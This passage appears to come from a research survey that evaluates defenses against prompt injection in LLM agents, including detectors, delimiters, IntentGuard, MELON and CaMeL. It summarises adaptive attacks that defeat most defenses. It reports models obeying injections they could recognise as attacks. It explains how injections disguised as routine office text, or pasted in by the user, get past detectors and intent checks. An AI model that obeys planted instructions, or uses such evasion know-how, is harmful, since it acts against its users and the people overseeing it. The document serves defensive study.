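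To isolate the effect of the delivery path, Biswas scored the same harmlessly worded instructions alone and inside a document. ProtectAI's average score fell from 0.52 alone to 0.07 inside a document. Length doesn't explain the drop, because the score was 0.600 with 600 characters of neutral padding but 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary document text around the instruction. This detector would therefore be worst at finding a hostile instruction in ordinary document text, such as an invoice, where a real attacker would put it. Prompt Guard gave the same instructions scores near zero whether they were alone or embedded, apparently because it reacts more to harmful wording than to the presence of an instruction.

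A separate threshold for documents would help some detectors. The Qwen judge distinguished attacks from harmless documents reasonably well, scoring a random attack from the last column above a random harmless document 91% of the time. It still missed 80.5% of those attacks because the threshold that suited chat prompts was too high for documents, and only 0.1% of harmless documents were flagged. ProtectAI scored the attack higher in only 42% of such pairs, which is worse than guessing, so no change of threshold would fix it.

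### Detectors that fail within one path

Even detectors built for planted attacks may work on only some of them. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors on three sets of planted attacks. Two of the sets, AgentDojo and the customer service simulation τ-bench, consist of tool results from agents. The third, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code. To get tool results that were certainly harmless, Liu replayed each benchmark's correct tool calls without a language model or any attack. The middle columns show the share of attacks caught when the threshold allows 1% false alarms. The last column uses each detector's default threshold.

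| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard was the best on BIPIA and among the worst on AgentDojo. The detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were essentially unrelated.

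The form of the training examples seems to explain much of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not as parts of tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the others, so training on the instructions as prompts did not help it detect them in tool results. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text like that in agents' inputs, did best on both agent benchmarks and shared no training data with any of the three benchmarks.

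False alarms accumulate over a task. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless tool results, and a task involves *n* of them, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ,

assuming that the errors are independent. AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless ones, which by this formula would interrupt about 71% of tasks, and the measured figure was 69.1%. A false alarm rate of 1% sounds negligible, but it would interrupt 18% of tasks with twenty tool results. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

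Some detectors work on both kinds of attack. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports good results on user messages that conflict with the operator's rules and on injections in tool results, with almost no errors on the injections. Neither test covers an honest user who pastes in an invoice containing an injection. *RouteGuard* (2026) describes a detector for poisoned skills that also works on ordinary planted injections. It uses signals inside the model rather than the text alone, which may make it less dependent on the kind of file that contains the attack.

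### Recognizing an attack and obeying it

A model that can spot an injection may still obey it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on web pages containing injections, most of them found on live websites. Each model classified every page and, in a separate run, carried out an ordinary task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it.

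This supports running detection as a separate step, even with the same model, but false alarms are again a problem. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall detection score of the prompted models but flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller detector on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection, so that it couldn't rely on a page's topic or layout. It beat every prompted model and wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean pages in HTML. When the software converted the same pages to Markdown, a simpler text format, the rate rose to 7.4%.

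### Instructions to an agent in a terminal

*INFUSE* tested defenses on agents that run commands in a computer's terminal. Its main tests covered 19 models, 40 tasks and 56 attacks planted in places such as files, file names and program output. The researchers tested the defenses on a smaller set of five models, 20 of the attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defense, attacks in this smaller set succeeded 58.2% of the time, three times the average for the whole benchmark.

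| Defense | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, a chat-safety classifier | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, a chat-safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing everything the agent reads | 41.9% |
| Delimiters that name the source | 25.7% |
| Instructions about whom to obey | 14.3% |

Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are mainly for spotting unsafe conversations. When the researchers used them instead to detect attempts to override an agent's instructions in files and program output, the models missed most of the attacks that mattered. Many of those attacks look like routine maintenance, such as adding a line to a settings file, and contain nothing a chat filter would flag as offensive.

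The most effective defense was also the easiest to build. The software puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to obey only the text inside them, and repeats this rule after everything the agent reads. The repetition may be important, because a single warning had almost no effect in the original spotlighting tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It may also help explain why delimiters did so much better here than in the banking experiment. The comparison is imperfect, since the three prompt-based defenses were tested on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models.

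With the bracketed instructions, the share of tasks completed rose by 42 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 17 on Gemma 3 12B. Paraphrasing made two models more vulnerable, including GPT-4o mini.

*INFUSE* contains only planted attacks, and the bracketed instructions could do harm when an attack arrives with the user's request. If the user pastes in an invoice that contains a hostile line, the software will put that line inside the brackets too. The model then gets a reminder after every step to obey only the bracketed text. Paraphrasing has a different problem with these attacks, because a program that strips commands out of the user's message would also strip out the user's request. The method in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) has the same problem, since it uses a model to extract the data from a tool result and remove wording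 that could trigger a malicious action.

### Judging intentions and actions

A detector has to recognize hostile text in any form. Some defenses instead check what the agent is about to do, which at first seems to make the delivery path irrelevant. An agent asked for a summary should not upload private files, whether the injected instruction arrived with the request or in stored content.

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, present a defense called IntentGuard, which works in three steps:

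1. As part of its reasoning, the model lists every instruction that it intends to follow.
2. Ordinary software compares the words of each listed instruction with the input to find where the instruction came from.
3. If it came from an untrusted part of the input, the software either asks the user for confirmation, or deletes the suspicious passage and runs the model again.

In web tasks with adaptive attacks, IntentGuard lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 8.5% on Qwen3 32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% on gpt-oss-20b. In all but one tested setting, agents completed as many ordinary tasks as before. Kang and colleagues expect the method to hold up against new attacks because attackers usually add instructions to get past a defense, and those should appear on the model's list of intentions too. The defense depends on the model making that list faithfully. Like other defenses that look for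 instructions, it misses false claims.

*The Attacker Moves Second* describes MELON, a defense that detects injections by comparing the agent's tool calls across two runs. The second run keeps the tool results but replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarize them. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the user's request can't be the reason for it, so MELON flags an injection in the tool results.

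Both methods need a trusted statement of what the user wants. In general, such a check allows an action *a* only if

J(*a*, *u*) = yes,

where *u* is the user's request and J is whatever decides that the action fits it. When the agent finds the invoice in the mailbox, the attacker can influence *a* but not *u*. When the user pastes the invoice, the hostile line becomes part of *u*, and an action that carries it out will appear to fit the request.

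In its simplest setting, IntentGuard trusts everything in the user's message, so it would trace the pasted line to a trusted source and let the agent proceed. MELON removes the user's request from the second run, which would remove the pasted line too. The agent would then send the files only in the first run, just as it would if the user had wanted them sent. Neither study includes this case, but these predictions follow from how the methods work.

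IntentGuard lets developers label any part of the input as untrusted, so they can label an attached invoice that way even though it arrives with the request. Kang and colleagues also suggest that a user who wants the agent to complete the to-do items in an email should explicitly mark that email as trusted.

A fixed limit on actions doesn't need *u*. A ban on sending private files outside the company, like CaMeL's rule about permitted readers, works however the injection arrives, but it also stops a user who has a good reason to send one.

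Limits tailored to each task are harder to get right. The *INFUSE* researchers adapted Progent and a simplified form of CaMeL to their terminal agents. Neither measurably reduced attack success on any of the five models, probably because terminal commands are so general. An agent allowed to edit a settings file for the user can make the attacker's edit with the same command. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed from 54.0% to 17.0%. The researchers caution that these results apply to their adaptations, not to every version of the two defenses. On the same kind of agent, Meta-SecAlign's training reduced attack success from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

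### Adaptive attacks on twelve defenses

Most of the figures so far come from fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports adaptive attacks on twelve defenses. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defenses in a contest.

Two of the twelve defenses target jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. RPO adds optimized wording to the prompt, and attacks on it succeeded up to 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers trains the model to resist jailbreaks, and attacks on it succeeded 100% of the time.

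The researchers tested the other ten on injections in data or tool results:

- Prompt-based defenses: repeating the user's request failed as badly as spotlighting, with attacks succeeding more than 95% of the time.
- Training: every attack tested on StruQ succeeded, often by imitating a system message. The rate against Meta-SecAlign was 96%.
- Detectors: the rate was above 90% for ProtectAI, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% for PIGuard.
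- Secret tests: Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under examination, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. The attacks got past it in every case. Against MELON they succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

PIGuard may have done better partly because it flags text so readily. Liu found that at its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo tool results.

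The study tested no defense against both jailbreaks and planted text, so it can't show whether protection against one carries over to the other. Neither group of defenses withstood a determined attacker. The successful texts often looked harmless. One described deleting a file as a company's normal procedure for rescheduling a meeting, and a detector could hardly flag that text without also flagging real office messages.

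These attackers had advantages that the sender of an invoice usually lacks. The automated attacks on detectors received the detector's score after every attempt, but a real attacker can get the same feedback by practicing on a copy, because several of these detectors are free to download. Human contestants had much less information, yet together they succeeded in every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

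Adaptive attacks also succeed against recent models, although some models resist them much better than others. Chen and colleagues started with injections from real websites, which succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. When the injections were revised based on the agent's responses, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against five other models. For attacks that had to change something beyond the agent's answer, such as a file or a message, the rates fell to 8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5.

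### Each defense on the other path

The table below combines these results with those for training and for software outside the model. "Not tested" means the studies cited for that defense include no test on the other path. The comment after "Not tested" is inferred from the defense's design.

| Defense | Where researchers tested it | On another path | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request | Tool results: success fell from 18.1% to 10.4% | Tool descriptions: no benefit (51.1% to 54.6%) | No loss of completed tasks |
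| Delimiters | Tool results: 18.1% to 17.4% in banking, 58.2% to 25.7% in a terminal | Tool descriptions: no benefit (51.1% to 53.9%) | None in banking, 18 points for one model in a terminal |
| Tool filter | Tool results: 0% | Tool descriptions: 0%, if the filter hides the hostile tool | Tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1% |
| Small detectors with thresholds set on chat prompts | Jailbreaks: missed 1% to 14% | Changes to the task in documents: missed 69% to 97% | Wrongly flagged 3% to 40% of documents |
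| Bracketed instructions | Files and terminal output: 58.2% to 14.3% | Not tested; a pasted line would be inside the brackets | From 17 points fewer tasks to 42 points more |
| IntentGuard | Web pages, adaptive attacks: 100% to 8.5% on one model | Not tested; trusts the user's message by default | No loss in all but one setting |
| MELON | Tool results, adaptive attacks: 76% to 95% succeeded | Not tested; a pasted line would look like the user's wish | A second run of the agent |
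| IH-Challenge training | Conflicts between roles: human attackers' success fell from 36.2% to 11.7% | Tool results: robustness rose from 44% to 100% on fixed attacks | Slightly worse conversation |
| Meta-SecAlign | Tool results: 1.9% with fixed attacks, 96% with adaptive ones | Not tested; trusts the instruction field | One or two points on most models |
| CaMeL, strict setting | Forged data in tool results: 0% | Not tested; a pasted line would reach the planning model | Tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5% |
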